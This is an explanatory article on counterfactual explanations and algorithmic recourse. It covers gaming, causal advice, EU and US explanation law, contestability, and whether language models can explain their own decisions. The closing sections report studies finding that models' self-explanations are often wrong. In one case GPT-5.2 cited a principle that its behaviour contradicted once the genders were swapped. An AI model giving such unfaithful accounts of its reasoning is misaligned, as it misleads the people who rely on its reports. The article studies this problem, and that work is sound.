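The three unobserved influences are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The patient can safely go out if Y is at least 0. The facility knows C and E but not Y, and approves the request if the probability that Y ≥ 0 is at least 50%.

C and E each differ from Y by an error with variance 1, so given C = c and E = e, Y follows a normal distribution with mean (c + e)/2 and variance 1/2. The probability that going out is safe is therefore Φ((c + e)/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This probability is 50% at the decision boundary, c + e = 0.

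Suppose a patient has c = −1 and e = 0. The probability that going out is safe is Φ(−0.71), or 24%, so the facility refuses permission. The counterfactual explanation is "If your examination result had been 1, we would have approved your request." The patient learns which answers to give, scores 1 the next day, and gets permission. But the answers have no effect on Y. Unobserved influences, such as the weather, have also changed since the first examination, so the only useful information the facility has about the patient is that c = −1. The probability that going out is safe is now Φ(−1), or 16%.

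When the facility retrains its model, the data for c = −1 and e = 1 contain both kinds of patient. If only one in ten has learned the answers, the probability is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 16%, or about 47%, and the updated model rejects all patients with these values. Such a small share is enough because the advice moves people only as far as the decision boundary.

Patients with a good general score do better. The facility would also refuse a patient with c = 1 and e = −2 and advise them to score −1. Their real probability the next day is Φ(1), or 84%, so the updated model still approves them. As more patients learn the answers, the decision boundary moves towards c = 0 and the examination counts for less. If the unobserved influences stayed the same from one day to the next, even these patients would not benefit, because everyone the facility refused had a probability below 50% and new answers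 would not raise it.

### How much the acceptance rate drops

König and colleagues measured the effect of retraining in five invented settings and one based on real data about first-year college grades. Each setting had one cause and one effect of the quality that the model predicted. The researchers assumed that changing the effect took less effort, so counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended changing the effect, while improvement-focused recourse recommended changing the cause. They generated advice for 5,000 people the model had refused in each invented setting and 1,000 in the college setting, and calculated what would happen if everybody followed it. They then retrained the model on data in which one third came from people who had followed the advice. The table shows how retraining changed the share of these people whom the model accepted, in percentage points, averaged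 over ten runs.

| How the variables are related | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, unobserved influences added | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, unobserved influences multiplied | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, unobserved influences added | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, unobserved influences multiplied | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
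| College grades | −81 | −81 | 0 |

In the fourth row, retraining hardly hurt the people who had followed counterfactual explanations, an exception that the paper's summary of its results omits. Improvement-focused recourse held up in every setting, including three that neither of the two proofs covers. No real people followed any advice in these experiments, though. Even for the college data, the researchers assumed a causal diagram, fitted equations to it and simulated the outcomes. Because they deliberately made gaming easy, the figures show how badly advice can fail when it recommends gaming, but not how often real advice recommends it.

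A company could avoid disappointing people by honouring the explanations it gives them. Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise that a lender must keep even if its model has changed. In their 2022 paper, König and colleagues object that if following the advice means gaming the model, the promise commits the company to decisions it knows are wrong. A promise about a degree would be much easier to keep, since a degree will normally count in a person's favour under any accurate model.

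### Designing the model with the advice in mind

A company could also stop using features that are effects of what its model predicts, such as GitHub activity. This removes the temptation to game those features, but it can make the predictions much less accurate, because effects are often good evidence. A less drastic option is to weight such features by how well they will predict once people have responded to the advice.

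Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, work out how to do this for models that score people by a weighted sum of features. For a given set of weights w, the recommended action is the one with the largest gain in score after subtracting its cost. If the cost grows with the square of the effort, the action is

a = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w

where C contains the cost of changing each feature, G adds up how a change in one feature passes on to others, and κ is larger the easier it is for people to act.

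Suppose κ is 2, work experience has a weight of 0.6 and a cost of 3, and GitHub activity has a weight of 0.3 and a cost of 0.5. If neither feature affects the other, the recommended efforts are 0.6/3 = 0.2 for experience and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for GitHub. People put three times as much effort into GitHub, although it has half the weight. If each unit of experience also adds half a unit of GitHub activity, the recommended effort for experience rises to (0.6 + 0.15)/3 = 0.25. Lowering GitHub's weight to 0.05 reduces the effort for GitHub to 0.1 and leaves the effort for experience at about 0.2. The person's own features don't appear in the formula, so everyone gets the same advice.

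The company then wants the weights that predict best after everyone has acted. Finding them directly is difficult because the search can get stuck at weights that no small change improves. Avasarala and colleagues therefore look for a stable model, one that stays the same when retrained on the data it has brought about. One of their procedures retrains the model completely in every round, and the other adjusts the weights slightly each time. Both provably approach a stable model if κ is small enough. The guarantee requires a smaller κ when actions take little effort or when changes spread widely from one feature to another.

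They tested the procedures on an artificial loan dataset with seven features and on records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan. On the loan data, complete retraining never reached a stable model when κ was 5, 10 or 15, whereas on the Taiwanese data it reached one within a few rounds at every κ they tried. The stable models predicted better than a model trained without regard to the advice, and their advantage grew with κ. They were also close to the best models that an extensive search found.

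The proofs guarantee convergence only for values of κ up to about 0.00000001, so they don't explain why the procedures worked at much larger values. The experiments also assume that the causal diagram is correct. In the Taiwanese data, the researchers replaced the record of who had defaulted with probabilities from another model, so the results can't show whether any customer would have become more likely to repay. The procedures minimise prediction errors, so they discourage gaming only to the extent that it causes those errors.

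### When nobody knows the causal diagram

The main objection to causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse is that they need causal knowledge that hardly anyone has. Predicting what an action will do for a particular person requires the equations of a structural causal model. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that if the features a person changes affect other features, success is in general guaranteed only if the true equations are known. No amount of data can identify those equations, even if it comes from a randomised experiment.

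The proof uses two models that differ in a single detail. Both contain a hidden whole number between 0 and K, with every value equally likely. When two of the observed variables are equal, a third variable takes the value of the hidden number in one model, and K minus the hidden number in the other. Each value of the third variable is equally likely in both models, so they produce the same data, with or without experiments. But if the two variables became equal for a person whose other features reveal that their hidden number is 0, the third variable would be 0 in one model and K in the other. If the third variable were savings, one model could predict a loan for this person and the other a refusal.

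This result rules out a guarantee, but advice can still have a high chance of success. Karimi and colleagues propose two methods that need only the causal diagram and leave a margin for error. One assumes that each variable is some function of its causes plus a normally distributed influence, and averages over all the functions that fit the data. The other makes no assumption about the form of the equations, and estimates the average effect of an action on people who are like the applicant in every feature that the action doesn't affect.

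They compared these methods with simpler ones on an artificial loan dataset with seven variables, including education, income and savings. Since they had written the equations themselves, they could check whether each recommended action would really have led to approval. For a linear classifier, the results were:

| Source of the equations | Actions that led to approval | Average cost (% of the features' range) |
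|---|---|---|
| The true equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| One set of linear equations, estimated from data | 19% | 15.4 |
| One set of flexible equations, estimated from data | 41% | 15.6 |
| Average over many possible equations | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

The least demanding action takes a person just across the decision boundary, so a small error in the estimated equations can be enough for a refusal. The methods that allowed for uncertainty avoided this by requiring larger changes. The difference in success rates was much smaller when the classifier was a random forest, with actions based on the two single estimates still succeeding 94% and 92% of the time.

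An average over similar people can mislead an individual. In the degree example, if a company required a random selection of applicants to get a degree, 55% of them would be qualified afterwards, so an estimate for the whole group would support recommending one. Among the applicants whom the model refused, the figure was 18%. Only an estimate that takes into account what can be inferred about them from the refusal would show that the degree is a bad investment. Karimi and colleagues consider the average more suitable when the unobserved influences are likely to change before the person reapplies.

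Both methods still require the diagram, and they assume that no hidden variable influences several features at once, which is hard to test. Causal discovery programs try to infer the diagram from data, but several diagrams often fit the data equally well. For example, a bank's records may show that people with higher incomes have more savings. Income may lead to savings, or savings may produce income through interest and dividends, and advice that works in one case could be useless in the other.

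Some newer programs, like CoGS in the third section, build causal relations into the search for a counterfactual, so any error in those relations carries over into the advice. *Causal CSSE* (Krauss, Balbino and Nobre, 2025) builds causal relations into a search that works by random variation, to make its suggestions more realistic.

A company can still avoid the worst advice with very little causal knowledge. For example, it can see that an automatic tool won't teach anyone to program, even if it has no equations or complete causal diagram, but it needs to know much more about cause and effect to tell an applicant whether a degree will be enough.

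### Costs that the lender can't see

All three kinds of advice minimise some measure of how hard a change is, and the lender has to choose that measure. As the second section explained, most programs scale each feature by how much it varies in the data. Barocas and colleagues object that this has little to do with how hard a change is for anyone to make. One lender's data might equate a year in the job with an extra £5,000 of income, and another's with £10,000, but neither figure reflects how hard it is for this applicant to earn more. The same change can be easy for one person and out of reach for another. Time matters as well. If six more months in the job would be enough, the applicant has no reason to spend them working for a raise, unless they need the money now and can move straight into a better-paid job.

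People may also overshoot the change that an explanation recommends. A model might favour applicants who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed for five or more, so someone who waits too long could end up worse off. Lenders also set interest rates, and an explanation that shows how to get an expensive loan may not help someone who would only accept a cheap one. The lender chooses which of the two to explain, and could choose the one that earns it the most.

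Features that matter to a lender usually matter elsewhere in a person's life too. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who is thinking of changing jobs to get better health insurance. An explanation that recommends more time in the present job doesn't account for what the person would lose by staying. Raising one's income may be a harder way to get a loan than the change an explanation recommends, but it may still be the better choice because it makes the rest of life easier. An explanation that mentions only income and debt can even lead to a refusal, because the applicant may change jobs without realizing that this could hurt the application.

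Lenders could take an applicant's health, family and plans into account if they knew about them. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the explanation is supposed to give people more control over their lives, but the lender would have to intrude on their privacy to make it useful. Showing applicants several alternatives, or letting them try out changes for themselves, would leave the choice to the people who know their own circumstances. But the more combinations applicants can try, the more they learn about the model, which many lenders want to keep secret.

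## Can a person use the explanation to challenge a decision?

A counterfactual explanation can help someone challenge a decision if it reveals that the organisation had a fact wrong, or that the model relied on a feature it should have ignored. It rarely shows that the prediction was wrong. The EU's highest court has nevertheless suggested that such an explanation could fulfil a company's duty to explain an automated decision.

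### What the law requires

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet had already given CK a score, which suggested very good credit standing, and told her that certain socio-demographic data counted equally towards it. It replied that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

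An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, and a court in Vienna later had to decide how to enforce the ruling. Its expert thought CK needed to see her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked how much of this the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required.

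The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the Vienna court hearing the case could find it sufficient to tell the applicant, CK, how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

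The Court came close to endorsing counterfactual explanations here, but left the choice to the Vienna judges. Describing the "extent" of a variation may also require more than one changed value. For example, CK might need to know which changes would have made no difference. The Court added that if the Vienna court found that the score Dun & Bradstreet gave her differed from the actual assessment, the company had to explain why.

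A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

Other laws create similar duties:

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can get | Applies from |
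|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, and about the significance and expected consequences | May 2018 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing | 20 November 2026 |
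| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, if they seriously affect a person | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |
| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit | The specific principal reasons | The 1970s |

The requirement that a decision be "solely" automated is less restrictive than it seems. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, notes that under a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, an agency's score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The Consumer Credit Directive requires only that the decision involve automated processing. Górski adds that Article 86 applies only where no other EU law gives the same right, so for consumer credit the directive applies instead.

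The date when Article 86 starts to apply is unclear because the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the obligations for systems such as credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, which are in one of the delayed sections.

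American lenders have to send refused applicants an "adverse action notice". The lender usually gives no more than four reasons in it, such as card balances that are too high compared with the credit limits, and can't simply state that the applicant's score was too low. The loan applicant from the first section might read "income too low" and "too little time in present job". These reasons don't tell the applicant what income would have been enough. A counterfactual explanation gives that figure, but it may leave out the time in the job.

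### Which explanation does the person need?

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask whether counterfactual explanations give people a basis for demanding that an organisation revoke a decision. They set a fairly low standard. The evidence must show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, but it need not be strong enough to win the case.

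The simplest error is a wrong fact. Suppose the applicant has spent five years in the job, but the bank recorded two. On the correct data, the classifier from the first section would have given a score of 30 − 10 + 25 = 45, just enough for approval. If the bank explains that it would have approved the loan after five years in the job, the applicant will notice the mistake. An equally valid explanation, that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, gives the applicant no reason to suspect one. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should instead show people their records and ask them to check. The GDPR already gives people access to their own data, under a separate part of Article 15.

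Discrimination is harder to discover without running the model. A candidate who learns that an employer's model would have selected them for an interview if they had been white may have enough to start a review. Huang and Grote argue that such an explanation counts even if a smaller change would also have led to an interview, because the choice of distance measure is open to dispute. Explanations written as advice are unlikely to reveal discrimination, because they leave out features that a person can't change, and these are often the ones a model isn't supposed to use.

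Testing these forbidden features one at a time isn't enough, for the reason given in the fourth section. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were changed. With ten forbidden features and one alternative value for each, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test.

Even the right counterfactual may be only part of what a person needs to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs, and employers rejected him after personality tests. A counterfactual showing that a better test result would have got him an interview would help him. But he would also have to show that his illness had lowered his result but didn't affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the claim about his work. Another applicant could receive the same explanation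 and have no such evidence.

The organisation chooses which explanation to send, and it may not want the person to find an error. Huang and Grote use the term "explanation hacking", from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, for choosing explanations that serve the organisation's interests. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would require the organisation to send the explanation that best helps the person understand why the model decided as it did. Huang and Grote reply that this isn't enough for a challenge. Race may not be the main reason for a rejection, but the rejected person can still object if a different race would have led to acceptance. The usual methods aren't guaranteed to report every cause of a decision, as an earlier section explained.

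### When the model could have been a different one

The explanation also depends on which model the bank uses. Suppose a second model calculates 0.5 × income − debt + 10 × years in the job and approves scores of 40 or more. It might be as accurate as the first on the bank's past loans, since two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Our applicant scores 15 − 10 + 20 = 25 and is still refused, but would now need an income of £60,000 instead of £45,000. A third model with the same accuracy might approve the applicant.

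Banks also replace their models as new data arrive. The nearest counterfactual is especially likely to fail under the new model because it lies right at the decision boundary. If the new model requires a score of 46 instead of 45, an income of £45,000 is no longer enough. An applicant who wants to test the explanation therefore needs access to the version of the model that made the decision.

One response is to look for a change that would work for a range of possible models. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju proposed such a method in 2021. For each candidate input, their program considers the model within the range that gives the worst result, and it then chooses the candidate whose worst result, together with its distance from the original, is smallest:

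minimise over x′: [the largest penalty for x′ under any model in the range] + λ × d(x, x′)

Suppose each weight in the loan classifier could change by up to 10%. In the worst case for the applicant, income is multiplied by 0.9, debt is multiplied by 1.1, and each year in the job adds 4.5 points instead of 5. The applicant then needs 0.9 × income − 11 + 9 ≥ 45, or an income of about £52,200.

An explanation that gives a larger change than the minimum needed is safer advice, but it can be worse evidence for challenging a decision. If a bank recorded an income of £30,000 for someone who earns £48,000, telling them that £45,000 would have been enough reveals the mistake, because they already earn more than that. They would not notice it if they were told £52,200, which is more than they earn.

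### Models that produce misleading explanations

A company could also train its model so that the explanations mislead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed how to do this by exploiting the way most programs search for counterfactuals. As explained in the second section, a search that moves in small steps can miss the nearest counterfactual, and the one it finds depends on where it starts.

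The researchers trained models for which the search found equally large changes for two groups when it started from people's real data. A small, specific alteration to that data made the search find much smaller changes for one group. In an invented example, men and women refused a loan might both learn that they need another £20,000 of income. But if the bank adds a tiny amount to a man's recorded debt before running the search, the search finds that £1,000 is enough. An auditor who compares the ordinary explanations sees no difference between the groups, while the bank can give the men advice that is far easier to follow.

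In experiments on loan and violent-crime data, the hidden alteration made the recommended changes up to 20 times smaller for the favoured group. The explanations the auditor saw were valid, since the recommended changes did alter the model's output. But smaller changes would also have worked, and an auditor often has no practical way to check that. Starting the search from many random points should make the trick harder. For a linear classifier, an exact method like that of Ustun and colleagues would prevent the trick, because the method doesn't depend on a starting point.

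This work increased interest in robust search methods, but these methods don't stop a company from choosing among honest explanations. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for a finished model, are unsuitable when the company and the recipient have opposing interests. A typical decision has so many defensible explanations that the company can pick one that suits it without deceiving anyone about the model.

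### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong output, such as a picture of a cat with a few changed pixels that a classifier labels as a dog. Searching for a counterfactual is essentially the same procedure as searching for an adversarial example, because both look for an input x′ that is close to the original input x but has a different output.

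The philosopher Timo Freiesleben argued in 2022 that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples in two ways. An adversarial example must be misclassified, as when a model fails to recognize a cat in an altered picture that still shows one, while a counterfactual only has to change the output, whether or not the new output is correct. A counterfactual explanation should also give the nearest input that changes the output, whereas an adversarial example only needs to be near enough for its purpose.

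The first difference is easy to apply to pictures, because people can see what they show, but much harder to apply to loans. Whether "an income of £45,000" is an adversarial example depends on whether someone with that income, the same debt and two years in the job really is creditworthy. The search doesn't use this information, and the bank may not have it. So the person who receives a counterfactual explanation usually can't tell whether the model is wrong about the changed case, their own case, or neither.

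### Can the explanation show that the decision was wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, turn this difficulty into a formal argument. They judge the bank by its own aims. It wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know in advance who they are, so it accepts some risk and sets a threshold τ. Given an applicant's true features x, it should approve if

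p(x) = P(the applicant repays | x) > τ.

The bank approves an application if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability, x̃ is the recorded data and τ is the threshold. A refusal is wrong by the bank's own standard if the true probability is above τ.

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with an income of £44,900, who then learns that the bank's model would have approved them at £45,000. The applicant objects that two such similar people should get the same decision. If this principle applies to the case, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval rather than the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual and a correct principle of this kind together establish an error somewhere near the applicant. They also give a counterexample showing that the two don't always establish an error in the applicant's own case.

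The principle itself is also doubtful close to the decision boundary. Even a bank that knew everyone's true probability of repayment would treat some nearly identical people differently, because it has to set a cutoff somewhere.

Other explanation methods have the same limitation. A LIME explanation might indicate that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances, which seems absurd. This can show that the model's estimates are inaccurate for some similar applications, but the refusal could still be correct. If a rule from Anchors conflicts with a sound reason for approval, it can show only that the decision on some similar application is wrong.

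Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence instead.

The first is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models in the same way, varying only arbitrary choices, and 35 approve the applicant while 65 refuse. Either the 35 or the 65 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about this applicant. This is a good reason to look at the case again, but it doesn't mean that the refusal has a 35% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is correct, the 35 mistaken models are the ones that approved.

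A second ground for a challenge is incorrect data. If the applicant can prove that the bank recorded the wrong values, and the model approves the loan on the right ones, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. To make this challenge, applicants need to see their data and run the model with other values.

The third is relevant information that the model never considered. For example, if a program flags a student's essay as cheating, the student could produce dated drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more features can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the model makes the best possible use of them. In practice, no bank has a model that can process every document an applicant might send, so a person has to judge the new information. They argue that the GDPR already supports all three, partly because Article 22 gives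 people the right to express their point of view.

These results don't contradict Huang and Grote on discrimination, a topic Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. If a model rejects someone it would have accepted had their race been different, that dependence on race is grounds for complaint even if the prediction was accurate. A counterfactual explanation can establish that dependence, but a dispute about whether an applicant will repay needs evidence from outside the model.

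In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would have been different if he weren't vegan. The model may have learned that vegans often lack iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. He can see from the explanation what to question, but he needs medical knowledge that it doesn't include to make his case.

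### Explanation or justification

Górski doubts that a technical explanation is the right thing to ask for. Companies can formally comply with the law by handing over weights or importance scores that customers can't use, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". A judge who refuses a claim has to justify the ruling with facts, legal provisions and arguments, but isn't expected to describe what happened in their brain. Similarly, a bank should explain which facts and rules support its refusal, rather than merely say that an expert system recommended it.

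Much of Górski's evidence concerns methods other than counterfactuals. In the studies the paper cites, people struggled with the outputs of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM (which highlights the parts of an input that mattered most). A counterfactual explanation is easier to read. In Górski's example, an applicant learns that they would have got credit at 50 or younger, which would give them grounds to complain about age discrimination. A bank can write a convincing justification after the fact without checking whether the reasons in it affected the model's output, a weakness that counterfactuals don't have.

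*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues more broadly that post-hoc explanations can't support a real challenge because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning that produced the output. This is too strong for counterfactual explanations, because running the model on the changed input tests the explanation directly. The paper also objects that similar cases can get very different explanations, which is harder to answer. Two applicants with almost the same data might be told about different features, and neither would know what the other was told.

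*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match the Act's requirements. The ranking can help a company choose a method, but if Górski is right, even the method that best fits the legal text could give customers explanations they can't use.

### Letting other people question the model

Several of these problems would be smaller if the company didn't control which changes get tested. Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Our applicant could ask about time in the job, and Behm could ask about the personality test. A set of varied explanations, such as DiCE produces, also gives the recipient more information, but the program still selects which explanations to include.

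The number of questions has to be limited because the answers reveal the model. Anyone told "£45,000" and "five years" can work out that the loan classifier gives a year in the job the same weight as £5,000 of income. Enough answers could allow a competitor to copy a model, or could reveal sensitive information about other people. People may also not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who understand the law and the model. A case worker who had seen earlier complaints might advise Yaojun to ask about his diet and medical conditions. Case workers would be expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable.

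An outside auditor could ask many more questions without making the answers public. The auditor could test all 1,023 combinations of ten forbidden features, keep a copy of the model version that made each decision, and compare it with other models of equal accuracy. European authorities already have some of the necessary powers. Under the GDPR they can demand all the information they need for their work, and Górski notes that the AI Act lets market surveillance authorities see source code. Given Slack and colleagues' results, an auditor should run the model directly rather than rely on explanations the company has generated.

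## Can a language model give counterfactual explanations of its own answers?

A language model can write counterfactual explanations of its own answers, but they often turn out to be wrong when checked. Models can usually name a large change to the input that would alter their answer, but they are much worse at naming the smallest such change.

Suppose a doctor describes a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 to a language model, which predicts a high risk of heart disease. The doctor asks what would have changed the prediction, and the model replies that it would have predicted a low risk if the blood pressure had been 110. This reply is a self-generated counterfactual explanation. The search methods in the second section find such counterfactuals by running the model on changed inputs until the output changes. Here nobody has run the model on a blood pressure of 110, so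 the reply is only a prediction of what the model would output.

The doctor can check it by describing the changed patient in a new conversation, where the earlier answer and explanation can't influence the response.

### A test with every possible input

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this check on thousands of cases. They also tested whether each explanation named the smallest change that would have worked. That change is usually too hard to compute for a large model, so they used tasks small enough to try every input. In the income task, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, given an age from 17 to 96 and one of 24 levels of education. That makes 1,920 possible people. The other two tasks had 1,600 possible houses and 1,936 possible heart patients. The researchers had the model classify every combination,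 written as text, which gave them the whole decision boundary.

They measured changes with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and takes the average:

d(x, x′) = average over all features k of |x′ₖ − xₖ| / rangeₖ

Ages in the income task span 79 years, so changing someone's age from 30 to 46 without changing their education gives a distance of (16/79 + 0)/2, or about 0.10. An explanation's excess distance is its distance from the original minus the distance of the nearest valid counterfactual from the original.

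The researchers tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. They gave each model two different instructions for explaining its predictions. One asked only for a counterfactual, and the other asked for the smallest possible change and specified how the researchers would measure it.

| | Any counterfactual | Smallest counterfactual |
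|---|---|---|
| Valid explanations, income task | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Explanations that named the smallest valid change, all tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Average excess distance of o3's valid explanations (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

Under the first instruction, o3's explanations were always valid, but many were trivial. When o3 had to change a house so that o3 would predict a price above $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Such an answer doesn't show where the decision boundary lies.

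Under the second instruction, the models usually changed too little, so most of their explanations were false. The few valid ones tended to be for cases already close to the boundary. The instruction also didn't help every model find the smallest change. On the income task, the larger DeepSeek-R1 model found it 19.7% of the time without the instruction and 4.2% with it. No model found the smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task, and generally stronger models had no clear advantage. Llama 3.3 70B showed the same trade-off in further tests with three other distance measures and 20 rewordings of each instruction.

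### Three possible causes

Mayne and colleagues tested three things that could have caused the failures.

The decision boundary might have been unstable, making an explanation valid when the model wrote it but invalid when the researchers checked it. To test this, they gave 50 rewordings of the income question to Llama 3.3 70B and increased the randomness of its answers. The predictions changed only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the invalid explanations stayed invalid under all 50 versions.

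The models might also have failed because they couldn't work out the distances. To test this, the researchers gave them a house and four alternatives and asked which alternative was nearest. Models that write out long reasoning before answering were right at least 98% of the time, and o3 was always right. The other models were right between 58% and 72% of the time, so trouble with distances could explain some of their failures but not o3's.

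The third possibility was that the models couldn't predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and found no attempt to do so. The model treated the classifier as a separate system it couldn't consult. Telling the model to predict its own response to each candidate raised validity on the house task only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and many of these predictions seemed wrong. Mayne and colleagues note that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would output in a separate conversation. This third explanation is the most plausible, but the direct evidence comes from one model, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

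### Results since 2025

Two studies from September 2026 asked models to make small changes to longer texts and got very different results. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. About 90% of the largest models' edits changed the model's own answer, compared with 4% to 51% for the smallest models.

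These results probably differ from those of the 2025 test because the task was different, not because models have since learned where their boundaries are. The ten models are no newer than those in that test, and one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, is closely related to the Llama model whose small changes to houses worked only 15% of the time. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" takes a film review well past the boundary, so the edit can work without the model locating the boundary exactly. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained, but not whether a smaller edit would have been enough.

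When each model was asked to list the words behind its answer before editing them, its edits were smaller and more closely matched the words people had marked as important, but they changed the answer no more reliably. An explanation can therefore look more sensible to a reader without being a better guide to the model's behavior.

Medical questions were harder. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave each of six models 150 multiple-choice exam questions and asked for the smallest realistic change that would make a specified alternative answer correct. Only 25.3% of the 900 attempts succeeded. In one success, the model doubled the weight of a 50 kg patient, and the drug dose doubled as it had predicted. In one failure, GPT-4o mini changed the patient from a man with an inflamed bowel to a woman but then gave the same answer as before.

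More than half of the failures left the answer unchanged, as in the 2025 study, and about a quarter changed too much. A version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly but produced valid counterfactuals only 10% of the time. No doctor checked the results, and GPT-4o mini, one of the models tested, made most of the judgments about whether a change was realistic.

Ordinary explanations, which give reasons instead of a changed input, do better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Other models tried to predict each model's answer to a new case that differed from the original in at most two features, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

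(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the score is 10/30, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

Most of this benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself. When the researchers substituted an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer, the scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Some explanations were also badly misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it had the car swerve and kill the men.

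Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found that explanations help people and other models predict answers to altered questions. The benefit depended on how the researchers altered the question. A stronger predictor gained about 15 percentage points, and a weaker one gained about 31.

These findings are compatible with the 2025 result. An explanation that correctly cites blood pressure can help a reader predict the model's answer for a patient with much lower blood pressure, even if the model can't identify the value at which its answer would change. None of these later studies measured whether a model can find the smallest valid change, so the 2025 result still stands for the models it covered, though it may not hold for the latest ones.

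### Experiments on the model

A more reliable method is to change the input and run the model again. A researcher can run a language model on both the original and the changed text as often as necessary, at little cost, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated at the same time. The model's replies may vary at random, but the researcher can collect many of them and compare how often each answer occurs with and without the change.

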